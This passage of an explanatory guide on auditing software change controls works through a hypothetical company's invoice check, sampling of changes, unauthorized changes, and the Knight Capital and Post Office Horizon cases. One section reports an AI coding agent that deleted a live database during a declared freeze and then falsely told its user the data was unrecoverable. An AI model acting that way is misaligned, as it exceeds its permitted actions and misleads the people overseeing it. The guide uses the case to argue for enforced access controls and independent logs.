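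A changed tolerance is easier to detect, but the auditor must decide whether it is part of the control. On 1 September of the second year, Averill's finance director approves an increase in the limit from 5% to 8%, with no change to the program. The limit determines which invoices the system blocks, and the AUASB text treats tables and other permanent data as part of the application. The auditor therefore can't verify under B29 that the control is unchanged, even though the May test may still show that the software compares invoices with orders correctly.

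The new test is short. The system should pass an invoice for $10,800 but not one for $10,801. Judging whether an 8% limit is still precise enough is harder. If Averill buys $40 million of goods a year, the extra three percentage points could let through up to $1.2 million of additional overbilling.

The change also means that two limits applied during the year. For an opinion on the controls at 31 December, the PCAOB lets the auditor test only the new limit, provided that it meets the company's objectives and has operated long enough to test. An auditor who relied on the check throughout the year when auditing the accounts would need evidence for both limits. The old baseline, with evidence of no change up to 31 August, could cover the first eight months, and the new test would cover the rest.

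The last example is the purchasing manager's monthly list of blocked invoices. The auditor finds the list complete in May, but the manager can edit the query that produces it. In October, she adds a filter for invoices above $5,000 to shorten the list, saves the query and forgets about it. She still reviews the list carefully each month, but it now omits blocked invoices of $5,000 or less.

There is no compiled program whose date the auditor could check, and Averill doesn't treat an edited query as a software change, so there may be no change record either. The auditor therefore can't assume they know about every change, even if everyone follows the rules. The report isn't entirely automated in any useful sense, because a person can decide what it includes each time it runs.

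If Averill locked the query and handled edits as program changes, the auditor could consider benchmarking the report. Until then, the auditor has to look at the query behind each list that matters, or count the blocked invoices in the database and compare the total with the list.

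## Testing how changes are approved, tested and released

Benchmarking depends on the controls over program changes, so the auditor has to test those controls as well as the invoice check. The auditor usually follows individual changes from the request to the live system and checks whether each control worked.

Averill's external auditor can take much of the detail from the IIA's change guide and from the June 2026 edition of GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM), which pairs each control with suggested audit steps.

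### One change from request to closure

Suppose some of Averill's suppliers start offering a 2% discount for payment within ten days, and the purchasing manager asks for a change to calculate it. The invoice check should still compare the full invoice with the order, but a developer could easily feed it the discounted amount by mistake. An invoice for $10,700 against a $10,000 order would then count as $10,486, which is below the limit of $10,500, and the system would pass it.

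| Step | Control | Evidence it leaves | What the auditor inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager authorizes the work before development starts | Ticket with the requester, reason and date | Whether the manager had the authority, and acted before anyone wrote code |
| Impact assessment | People who know the system list what the change could affect, and plan the tests and a way to undo it | Written assessment, test plan, rollback plan | Whether the assessment mentions the invoice check |
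| Build | The developer works on a copy, and the code repository keeps every version | Version history with author, date and ticket number | Whether the edits match the request |
| Test | IT staff run the test plan, and developers fix the faults | Test data, results, list of faults | Whether the tests cover invoices on both sides of the limit, and what happened to each fault |
| User acceptance | Purchasing staff try the change and accept it | Sign-off, with the cases they tried | Whether they tried the version that later went live |
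| Approval | A manager or board approves the release | Name and date of the approver | Whether approval came after the tests and before the release, from someone other than the developer |
| Migration | Someone outside the development team moves the approved version into the live system | Release log | Who moved it, who else could have, and whether the live version is the approved one |
| Verification | Staff confirm that the change works in the live system, or undo it | Results of the check, record of any rollback | Whether they checked every server |
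| Closure | The change manager closes the ticket when the record is complete | Closed ticket, with links to any later incidents | Whether faults or follow-up work remain open |

The order of approval and testing varies between companies. In the IIA's sample process, a change advisory board (a group of business and IT leaders who review proposed changes) authorizes the work before testing, and someone approves the change again just before release. The first approval can't replace the second because the board gives it before the test results exist.

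Much of the inspection consists of comparing names and dates. If the board approves the discount change on 12 June, the developer edits it again on 13 June, and the release manager puts it live on 14 June, the ticket is complete but nobody approved the version that went live.

A ticket may show that the release manager moved a change into production, but it doesn't show whether the developer could have done so too. The IIA's program therefore has the auditor confirm that the people who approve changes can't put them into production, and its guide suggests checking users' access profiles to see who can.

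A change can have complete records and still be faulty. If nobody considers the invoice check during the impact assessment, the testers may test only the discounts. Those tests pass, the purchasing staff accept the result, the board approves it, and Averill releases a broken check with every signature in place. GAO suggests that auditors consider whether the test data represent the conditions the change will meet in the live system. Here, the data would need to include an invoice for $10,501 from a supplier that offers the discount. If the testers left that case out, the auditor can run it.

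### A release that missed one server

Even a well-tested change can fail at migration. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after a migration failure, according to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

To take part in a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight was adding code to its order router, which sent orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. The router ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

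When trading began, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market. This function used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because those servers also began to run Power Peg. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

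Comparing the live code with the approved code would have revealed the problem on the eighth server, but only if someone had compared all eight copies. Even a perfect record of the request, tests and approval would not have revealed it.

### Design and operation

According to the SEC, Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to review the release. GAO (2026) would class this as a deficiency in design, because a necessary control was missing. GAO asks auditors to assess whether a control's design could achieve its purpose, whether the organization has put the control into use, and whether it operated effectively during the period.

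Suppose Averill requires its release manager to compare the code on every server with the approved version after each release. If she works from a list of servers that nobody updates, the control has a design fault and will miss new servers however careful she is. If the list is right but she has never done the comparison, Averill hasn't implemented the control. If she does the comparison all year except in August, when she is away and nobody covers for her, the control doesn't operate consistently.

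The auditor needs different evidence to show that the controls are well designed, that they exist, and that they worked all year. The written policy helps the auditor assess the design, but GAO warns that such documents don't show that anyone follows them. Tracing the discount change through all nine steps would show that the controls exist. Watching the release manager at work is good evidence for that day, but it doesn't show what she did on other days. To find out whether the controls worked all year, the auditor has to look at changes from the whole year.

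It makes sense to assess the control's design before testing its operation. If the list of servers is wrong, 25 records showing that the release manager checked against it won't help the auditor.

### What a sample of 25 can show

Under the IIA's audit program, auditors select a sample of changes and confirm that the controls worked on each from start to finish, but the program doesn't give a sample size. GAO gives ranges for controls that operate infrequently, such as five to nine items for a weekly control. For larger populations, it expects statistical sampling. Auditors use judgment to set the sample size, based partly on the exception rate they expect and the highest rate they could tolerate.

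Averill's auditor draws 25 of the year's 400 changes at random. Before looking at them, the auditor defines an exception as any change that went live before someone with the authority approved it. None of the 25 is an exception, which is reassuring, but the auditor hasn't seen the other 375 changes.

Suppose 44 of the 400 changes, or 11%, lacked approval. The chance that the first change drawn was approved is 356/400, the chance that the second was also approved is 355/399, and so on. Multiplying all 25 fractions gives a 4.9% chance that every change in the sample was approved. So if the exception rate were 11% or more, the auditor would see a clean sample less than one time in twenty. In auditors' terms, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below about 11%. There could still be as many as 43 unapproved changes. To bring the limit down to 5%, the auditor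 would need a clean sample of 55.

The arithmetic assumes that the list of 400 is complete and that each entry is one change. The IIA describes "blanket" tickets that record a group of changes, such as a month's firewall updates. If one ticket covers 30 changes, the auditor has to decide whether to sample tickets or changes. Organizations also approve some types of low-risk change in advance, so the auditor must check that each change made under such an approval belongs to the approved type.

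GAO allows one sample of changes to cover several systems only if the change process and approvals are consistent across them. Otherwise the auditor draws a separate sample for each system, since 25 changes from the purchasing system would not support a conclusion about another system.

A low exception rate gives limited assurance about any single control. If one of the 400 changes broke the invoice check, a random sample of 25 would include that change about 6% of the time. A sample with no exceptions therefore can't replace the comparison of program versions that benchmarking requires.

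Suppose one of the 25 changes went live on a Tuesday but was approved the following Thursday. That one exception raises the upper limit on the exception rate from 11% to about 17%, or 68 of the 400 changes. If the auditor had planned to tolerate no more than 11%, the sample no longer supports relying on the control.

The auditor would first ask what happened. If Averill can produce an email in which the right manager approved the change on Monday, there may be no exception. If the only person who could approve purchasing changes was on leave, other changes from the same weeks may have the same problem, and the auditor should check those too. Reading the code of the late-approved change may show that it was harmless, but it wouldn't show whether Averill released other changes without approval.

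Auditors can also test more changes. A sample of 40 with one exception gives the same 11% limit as a sample of 25 with none, but only if the auditor chose 40 at the start. An auditor who begins with 25 and adds 15 only after finding an exception has two chances to pass a bad process. If the exception rate is 11%, that auditor would pass the process about 7.5% of the time, rather than 5%.

Averill might also have a compensating control, such as having someone outside the development team compare releases with approvals each week. GAO requires evidence that a compensating control is well designed, in use and effective. If Averill has no such control, the auditor will generally conclude that the change controls have a deficiency, and may have to test the invoice check directly instead of benchmarking it.

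### Does approval make changes safer?

A clean sample shows that Averill usually approves its changes, but not that approval is effective. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has published relevant figures from a review of over 1 million changes. It asked 23 wholesale, retail and insurance firms for 18 measures of their technology changes and the resulting incidents in 2019. It also studied full change and incident logs from four more firms, sent questionnaires to board members and held workshops.

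About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, roughly an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The figure is approximate because the FCA gives the number of incidents as over 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, and 3.8% of those caused an incident, although major changes generally get more scrutiny. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance these boards provide and suggested that many of them do more to coordinate changes than to check them.

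The FCA's figures don show whether the boards help, because they don't compare major changes that went to a board with similar ones that didn't. Firms call a change major because they think it is high-risk or could have a large impact, so major changes would probably cause more incidents with or without a board. People at the FCA's workshops attributed the higher rate to complexity and the difficulty of breaking major changes into smaller parts. If the same changes would have caused incidents 6% of the time without a board, then 3.8% is a good result.

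The approval rate is hard to interpret too. A developer who expects questions about the rollback plan may write a better one, and a manager may withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The vote might then be a formality even though the board had improved the changes. A board that approved everything without reading it would have the same voting record. Averill's auditor could try to tell these cases apart by checking whether the board's questions led to any edits between the early drafts and the final proposals.

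In 2019, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google, published a survey in its *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Organizations that required an external body, such as a change board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. The survey also found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failed changes.

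But the survey can't establish which came first, since a company with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing. DORA's measure of performance also includes speed, and a board that meets once a week will slow releases whether or not it improves their quality.

The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more success with their changes, as did firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year. These are correlations from a small number of firms, so they don't show that a firm would do better if it changed its release schedule.

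None of this research measures the failure that matters most to Averill's auditor. If the discount change broke the invoice check, the purchasing system would keep running with fewer blocked invoices, and nobody would record an incident.

Approval is also meant to stop developers from releasing changes that nobody else agreed to, and an auditor can reasonably rely on it for that. The impact assessment and the tests are better evidence of whether an approved change affected the invoice check.

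### When the software enforces the approval

Some companies use continuous deployment, in which a pipeline (a chain of automated tools) tests each change and, if it passes, moves it into the live system, a step a person used to do. Of the firms in the FCA's review that released changes at least once a week, 78% had a mostly or fully automated release process.

Suppose Averill adopts this approach. A developer now submits each change as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The pipeline won't accept the request until the tests pass and someone other than the author approves it.

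Averill's review rule is now an automated control, so the auditor can test it in much the same way as the invoice check. In a test copy with the same settings, the auditor submits an unapproved change and confirms that the pipeline rejects it. The auditor also tries approving a change from its author's own account, and adding code to a change after a colleague has approved it. If the pipeline handles all three cases correctly, the auditor has evidence about every change that went through it under those settings.

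This conclusion depends on the settings staying the same, just as benchmarking depends on the invoice check staying the same. GAO's manual suggests that auditors inspect the settings of the tools that manage development and changes, and test who has access to them. At Averill, the auditor needs to know who can turn off the review rule, whether it applies to administrators, and whether anyone can release code without using the pipeline. As with the invoice limit, someone could switch the rule off briefly and then restore it, so the auditor also needs a log that records changes to the settings and that administrators can't edit.

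The pipeline's records may also make sampling unnecessary. GAO notes that automated audit tools can test every item in a population. Averill's auditor could search all 400 changes for any approved by their own author, which would remove sampling uncertainty. The auditor would still have to check that the records are reliable. A developer with two accounts, for example, could approve their own work without appearing in the results.

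A pipeline can require an approval, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads the code. This matters more as AI tools write more of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code edits) by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged into the main code per engineer.

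By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around 50%.

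An auditor who checked only that each change had an approval could miss this shift, because an approval clicked without comment satisfies Averill's rule just as a careful review does. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If Averill did the same, every change could have a valid approval even though no person had looked at some of them. The auditor would have to find out which accounts the pipeline accepts as reviewers. If the same AI model writes and approves a change, it may miss the same problems in both steps, so it's doubtful that this counts as segregation of duties.

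The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss some defects and that they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Reversals have the same weakness as the FCA's incidents, because a change that breaks an invoice check is not reversed until someone notices the problem.

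*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code and propose changes, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

But when people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Volunteers on open-source projects don't work under a company's change controls, so their habits may be a poor guide to what happens at Averill.

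Averill's auditor can look for the same signs in the pipeline's records, which include when each reviewer approved a change and what they wrote. If someone approved a 600-line change to the purchasing program 40 seconds after it arrived, the approval meets the rule, but the auditor should probably read that change.

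## Unauthorized changes and developer access to live systems

An unauthorized change is one that reaches the live system without the required approval, whether through malice, haste or mistake. A developer who makes such a change has little reason to open a ticket for it, so auditors who choose the changes they test from a company's tickets are unlikely to find it.

Suppose the log on Averill's live system shows 400 program changes for the year, but the ticketing tool holds only 380 change records. Each record matches one entry in the log, so 20 changes have no record. The auditor draws 25 of the 380 records and finds a proper approval on every one. This test provides no evidence about the 20 unrecorded changes, and even testing all 380 records would not reveal them.

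The problem here is whether the population is complete, meaning that the list the auditor samples from contains every change. To test this, the auditor has to start from the live system. Suppose its log has 400 entries, 20 of which have no ticket, and the auditor draws 25 entries and looks for a ticket for each. The chance that all 25 have one is about 27% (380/400 × 379/399 and so on), so the auditor has about a 73% chance of catching at least one unrecorded change. A full reconciliation, which matches every log entry to a ticket, finds all 20.

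| Changes with no record | Chance that 25 tickets reveal one | Chance that 25 log entries reveal one | Found by matching all 400 entries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 28% | 5 |
| 20 | 0% | 73% | 20 |

If developers enter a ticket number with every release, a short program can match all 400 entries, so auditors have little reason to sample. Without ticket numbers, someone has to match file names and dates by hand, which can take days.

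The auditor should match each change in the log to a record, because comparing totals can hide unrecorded changes. If Averill had canceled 10 of the 380 recorded changes before release, only 370 records would match the log and 30 changes would have no record, but the totals would still differ by only 20. The auditor should also match the records to the log. If Averill closed a ticket as "released" but the log has no entry for it, the log may be incomplete.

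An unrecorded change may still have been authorized. When the auditor asks about the 20 unrecorded changes, Averill might produce emails in which the right manager approved 12 of them, and show that 5 were vendor patches that installed automatically. Nobody can explain the other 3. If one of those altered the purchasing program, the auditor has to read the code or test the invoice check again.

Companies can do this reconciliation themselves as a regular control. The IIA suggests comparing the number of changes made in the live system with the number authorized for the same period, and investigating any difference. It also says that companies with effective change management accept no unauthorized changes. But a company that never looks for unauthorized changes will also report zero, so the auditor should find out how Averill arrived at its figure.

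### Who could edit the log?

The reconciliation finds all 20 changes only if the log contains them. A developer who can delete log entries could release a change and then delete its entry, and the auditor would find no record of the change in either list.

Administrators of the operating system are usually the people most able to do this, because it runs underneath the application and often stores its logs. The AUASB appendix on general controls warns that such access can let someone override other controls, for instance by taking over another user's credentials or running unauthorized programs. An administrator at Averill could therefore make a change under a colleague's name and also delete the entry.

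Averill can reduce this risk by sending each log entry, as soon as the system writes it, to a separate server that the purchasing system's administrators can't access. The auditor then checks who can alter or delete entries on that server, and who can switch off the copying. If the entries are numbered consecutively, the auditor can look for gaps. The auditor can also pick a few changes that are known to have happened, such as a release that users remember, and look for them in the log.

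The log also has to cover every server. At Knight Capital, the faulty code was on one of eight servers, and a list drawn from the other seven would have looked complete.

The auditor can receive an incomplete list even when the log itself is sound. An IT manager who exports the log to a spreadsheet and emails it could delete rows or accidentally set the date filter to start in February. The auditor can avoid both problems by watching someone run the query, reading its filters, and taking the file directly.

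File monitoring gives evidence that doesn't depend on the release log. Every hour or so, monitoring software calculates a fingerprint of each program file, a short code that changes if the file does, and compares it with the previous one. If a fingerprint changed at 2 a.m. on 9 August and the log has no release that night, somebody changed the file outside the usual release process. The software would miss a change that someone makes and reverses between two checks.

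### Routes into the live system

Reconciliation finds an unauthorized change only after it has gone live, whereas segregation of duties is supposed to prevent it. If developers can't approve or release their own changes, they need an accomplice to put through a dishonest one, and the second person might also notice honest mistakes. According to the IIA's sample audit program, the person who tests a change should ideally also not be the one who wrote it.

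Averill could have this division in its written procedures and still leave ways around it.

| Route | Preventive control | Detective control | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | Developers have no permission to release changes | Someone outside the development team reviews who made each release | Compare the people who can write code with the people who can release it, then look for releases by anyone on both lists |
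| Shared administrator account | Staff use named accounts, and a password vault lends the shared one to one person at a time | A manager matches logins to loans from the vault | Start from the system's own login history and look for a matching loan |
| Direct database edit | Developers can read live data but not alter it | The database logs edits made outside the application, and someone who can't make them reviews the log | Get the list of accounts with write access from the database itself, and trace a selection of edits to approved requests |
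| Configuration screen | Only a few roles can alter settings, and a second person must confirm | The finance director receives every change to a payment setting | Try to alter the invoice limit from a clerk's account in a test copy, and inspect the history of the live setting |
| Build pipeline | Few people can alter the pipeline or use its release account | Software compares live programs with those built from approved code | List who can use the release account, and look for releases that didn't start in the pipeline |

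The two lists of people are hard to compare because the same developer may be "jchen" in the code repository and "chen_j2" on the live server. The auditor may need to match accounts to staff records. People also accumulate access as they change jobs, so a developer who spent a year in IT support may still have the permissions she needed there.

A complete log may still not show who acted if people share an account. If four people know the password to ADMIN01 and that account raised the invoice limit at 9:40 p.m., the auditor knows the time and the account name but not which of the four to ask. Accounts that developers borrow to fix urgent faults raise the same problem.

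Averill's log of 400 entries records only program releases, so even a complete log omits direct edits to data and changes to settings. If a database administrator raises an order from $10,000 to $15,000, or a clerk raises the limit to 8%, no program changes, and reconciling all 400 entries would not reveal the change. The auditor needs a separate list for each route that matters to the invoice check, with direct edits taken from the database's log and settings changes from the configuration history.

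The pipeline is the easiest route to overlook because it releases every change through its own account, so the log shows the same account name each time. Anyone who obtains that account's credentials can release a program directly, and the log entry will look like the other 400. Auditors can still check whether the entry matches an approved change, but they can't tell from the account name that the release was unauthorized.

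### Teams too small to divide the work

Suppose Averill owns a small distributor with two programmers. Both write and release changes, and each covers for the other during holidays. If one lost release rights, nobody could repair the system when the other was ill.

The IIA accepts that segregation of duties isn't always feasible, but where it isn't, it expects detective or monitoring controls, which the auditor should test. At the distributor, the finance manager could receive a list of the week's changes every Monday, match them to requests from the business, and ask about any that don't match. She doesn't write code, so she could pay an outside developer for a few hours to read any change to the payment programs.

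The reviewer must get the list of changes directly from the live system, because a programmer who prepares it can leave out his own change. The auditor can test the review by picking changes from the log and checking whether they appear on the lists she reviewed, and whether she asked about changes that had no request. Her initials on each page are weaker evidence, since she could initial a list without reading it.

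The less often she does the review, the more damage a bad change can do. If the distributor buys $6 million of goods a year, a broken payment control could affect about $500,000 of purchases between monthly reviews, or $115,000 between weekly ones. The review doesn't stop the payments from going out, though the distributor might later recover some of the money from suppliers.

Some small companies have fewer duties to separate. If the distributor used a simple commercial package whose code it couldn't alter, the programmers would have no program changes to release, and the auditor could concentrate on who has administrator rights in the application. For simple packages, the AUASB appendix treats monitoring of conflicting access as not applicable because the software can't enforce a separation of duties.

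### Having access and using it

An auditor who finds that a developer could release her own changes has found a deficiency, but not necessarily an unauthorized change. The auditor can then check whether the developer used that access.

Suppose the former support worker still has an administrator account on Averill's purchasing server, but the account's history shows no logins since she changed jobs in March. If the history is complete and she couldn't edit it, she hasn't used the account since then. She may still know the password to a shared account, so the auditor should check its logins too.

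If the history shows nine logins, the auditor needs to know what she did each time, because a login record shows only that someone connected. The auditor could compare the nine dates with the release log and the database's log of edits, or read a record of the commands she typed, if Averill keeps one. It is reassuring if each login matches its own approved support ticket, though she could have done something else during the same session.

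Some systems store only the date of the last login. A last login on 2 March rules out any later use, but a last login on 28 December doesn't show how often the account was used earlier in the year. Companies also delete old logs. If Averill keeps login records for 90 days, an auditor who asks for them on 15 January will get records only from mid-October onward, and has no evidence about the first nine months of the financial year.

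The people with the widest access can often edit the logs, so the logs may be least reliable for the users the auditor most needs to check. If reliable logs show that nobody used the excess access, the auditor may be able to rule out changes to the invoice check by this route during the year. The deficiency remains until Averill removes the access, because she could still log in.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

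The UK Post Office's accounts depended on Horizon, a system that its supplier Fujitsu built and ran for branches across the country. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches, and the Post Office pursued them for shortfalls that Horizon showed. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of faulty Fujitsu software.

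During those years the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, found weaknesses on nearly all the routes in the table above. Its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) covers Horizon and POLSAP, the Post Office's SAP accounting system. The published copy is dated "XX August 2011" and may be a draft. In POLSAP, 20 accounts could both develop changes and release them. Between 1 April and 26 November 2010, five users with development access put 30 packages of changes live. The auditors didn't report that any of these packages was harmful.

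On Horizon, three developers could manually release changes to the live system. Their manager told the auditors they needed this access for support work, but the auditors could not get authorized documentation to support each developer's last login. For automated releases, 122 accounts could send changes to branch counters and 114 could send them to the central systems. The auditors tested 25 accounts and found that 11 should not have had this access, including 9 that belonged to former Fujitsu employees.

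The Post Office also had no independent review of a system-generated list of all the changes that went live. Ernst & Young warned that unauthorized changes could therefore go undetected, and recommended that the Post Office review such a list periodically. The Post Office replied that it would check changes through "a periodic sample and exception review". This could catch unrecorded changes only if the sample came from the live systems rather than from Fujitsu's change records.

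In the previous year's audit, the auditors examined four fixes to Credence, a reporting system that another supplier, Logica, maintained. They found no evidence that anyone had approved the fixes for release, and Logica's staff told them the fixes couldn't be linked to the tickets that had prompted them. Some users could also redesign Credence reports, including ones the Post Office might use as audit evidence, without any documented request, test or approval. Management answered that administrators owned the reports used for critical work. Credence was outside the scope of the 2011 audit, so Ernst & Young couldn't confirm that anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

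In 2012 the auditors saw improvement, especially in segregation of duties. But Ernst & Young's *Control themes and observations* (2012) still lists seven shared accounts with unrestricted access to POLSAP, including the ability to both process and approve financial transactions. On Horizon, the APPSUP role still had inappropriate privileges on the branch database server.

The Post Office replied that support staff needed broad access because nobody could predict what they would have to repair out of hours. It considered continuous monitoring by Fujitsu and a monthly report to its information security forum enough to deter abuse, and saw no need for further controls. Ernst & Young accepted monitoring where the Post Office had judged prevention impossible, but warned that the manual checks would work only if staff kept doing them.

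Evidence from the company's payroll department gave that warning some support. Each month, payroll managers were supposed to review 10% of the forms requesting changes to employees' records. In early 2010, Ernst & Young found evidence that they had reviewed 33 of 500 forms in one month and 24 of 656 in the next.

The weaknesses also made the audit more expensive. According to Post Office's *Report on Ernst & Young Management Letter*, a slide summary of the auditor's follow-up, the auditors had to rely on extra testing of security and change control to cover the full year.

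On 27 September 2011, Angus Grant, the audit partner, met Alice Perkins, who chaired the Post Office. Eastern Eye's *Former Post Office chair was told of IT issues amid fraud cases* quotes her handwritten note, which describes Horizon as "a real risk for us", meaning for the auditors. Perkins told the public inquiry that she didn't connect this with the prosecutions, according to the BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011*.

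Royal Mail Holdings' *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* (2024, the year the inquiry published it) documented the connection. The paper, written for the audit committee of the Post Office's then parent company, set out to explain why the Post Office could rely on Horizon's controls despite both the audit findings and possible challenges to the system's integrity.

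In December 2019, after a trial with IT experts on both sides, the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in July 2025 that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on 8 July that he was some months from finishing the rest of his report, which may assign blame.

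In their 2011 letter, the auditors reported who could change programs and data, and some of the changes those people made. They didn't show that anyone had altered a subpostmaster's account, so the letter wasn't proof that Horizon's figures were wrong. Strict access controls would not have removed bugs from properly approved code. In 2012, Ernst & Young had no significant findings from its tests of branch controls.

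The auditors also had a different purpose from the courts. They were checking whether the accounts of the whole Post Office were materially wrong. A false shortfall of £25,000 at one branch would barely affect those accounts, but a subpostmaster could lose her business and her good name over it. A court deciding her case needed to know whether anyone could have altered that branch's data, and whether reliable logs could show that nobody had. After the audit findings, the Post Office should have asked both questions before it relied on Horizon in another prosecution.

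### When the developer is an AI agent

The Post Office expected monitoring to deter abuse because people who know they are being watched have something to lose. This reasoning is much weaker for AI coding agents, which write code and run commands from a person's written instructions.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

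Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and said such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change the code.

Lemkin published his account as events unfolded, and Replit confirmed the deletion. One person's trial of a new tool can't establish how often agents delete data despite a freeze, but it shows that a freeze is not an effective preventive control if it exists only as an instruction. The agent had permission to delete the data, and nothing in the database enforced the freeze. An agent with read-only access to live data can't delete it, even if it disregards its instructions.

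Controls written for people need other changes to cover agents. If an agent works through a developer's account, the log will show the developer's name on changes she never saw. Averill could instead give each agent its own account, with a named person responsible for it, and remove the account when the project ends, since human resources won't notify IT as it would when an employee leaves.

The finance manager's Monday review is suited to a programmer who makes a handful of changes a week, but an agent could make hundreds of edits in a morning. Blocking a forbidden command before it runs is much safer than finding it in a log six days later.

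An agent's report of its own work is also poor audit evidence, as the false message about Lemkin's data illustrates. The auditor should use logs that the agent can't edit. The written instructions that guide an agent or chatbot need protection too, since an unapproved edit can change its behavior without changing any code.

An auditor can test the freeze at Averill by using the agent's credentials to try to edit the purchasing database directly. If the database rejects the edit, the result doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a request, and it holds for as long as the permissions stay the same. This is a better test than asking the agent, in a test copy, to alter the database. Twenty refusals would be weak evidence, because the agent might comply on the twenty-first attempt or when someone words the request differently.

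## Emergency changes

An emergency change is an urgent change, usually to repair a fault, that a company puts live through a shortened procedure, completing some of the steps afterwards. Suppose Averill's purchasing system crashes at 7 p.m. on 11 November, five hours before it must send the week's payments to suppliers. The change board doesn't meet for another six days, so Averill needs a way to release a fix that evening.

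A pre-approved change can be just as quick as an emergency change because the board has already considered its risks, which nobody has done for a fix that a developer wrote an hour ago. The FCA calls a pre-approved change a standard change and defines it as low-risk, relatively common and carried out by a set procedure. For example, Averill might load new exchange rates every Monday under a single approval that covers all such loads.

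Most patches are not emergencies. The IIA advises companies to test patches and bundle them into scheduled releases. A patch becomes an emergency change when the company can't wait for the next release, for instance because criminals are already exploiting the weakness it repairs.

An emergency change differs from an unauthorized one because someone with the authority has allowed it. Averill's procedure lets an on-call manager permit an urgent fix by phone, provided that the systems manager reviews and approves it within two working days. A developer who releases the same fix without calling has made an unauthorized change, even if it works. The fix is also unauthorized if the on-call manager permits it but the systems manager never approves it.

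The emergency procedure is itself a control. Without one, the developer would have to choose between leaving suppliers unpaid and breaking the rules.

### What waits until afterwards

The developer finds that the invoice check crashes when an order has no currency code, and that 60 orders lack one. She changes the program to skip the check for those orders and tries the fix on one invoice. She then phones the on-call manager and releases the fix at 9:30 p.m., before the payments go out at midnight.

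| Step | Ordinary change | Emergency change | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager authorizes the work in a ticket | The on-call manager agrees by phone | A ticket with the incident number, the times and the reason for the urgency |
| Impact assessment | People who know the system write it | The developer and manager talk for a few minutes | A written assessment the next working day |
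| Testing | IT and purchasing staff run the full test plan | The developer tries the case that failed | The rest of the plan, including invoices on both sides of the limit |
| Approval | A manager or board approves the tested version | The phone call stands in for it | The systems manager reads the code and test results within two working days |
| Migration | Someone outside the development team releases the change | The developer releases it from an emergency account | Averill closes the account, and someone else reviews the log |
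| Source code | Averill builds the live program from the code repository | The developer may edit the live copy | She copies the fix into the repository |

GAO's manual, *FISCAM*, has separate objectives for planned and emergency changes. Organizations should authorize, analyze, test and approve planned changes before release, and document, analyze and review emergency changes. This allows Averill to postpone some tests of an emergency change, but it should still do the ones it has time for. A five-minute test of an invoice for $10,501 against a $10,000 order with no currency code would have shown the developer that her fix let it through.

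Emergency changes still need to be documented. The IRS (2026), the US tax authority, requires staff to record and track all changes in an approved system. The Secure Controls Framework's *Documenting Emergency Changes*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, adds that the record should explain why staff could not follow the standard procedure. The explanation should be specific enough for a reviewer to check, such as "payments due at midnight, board meets on the 17th" rather than just "urgent".

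### Emergency access accounts

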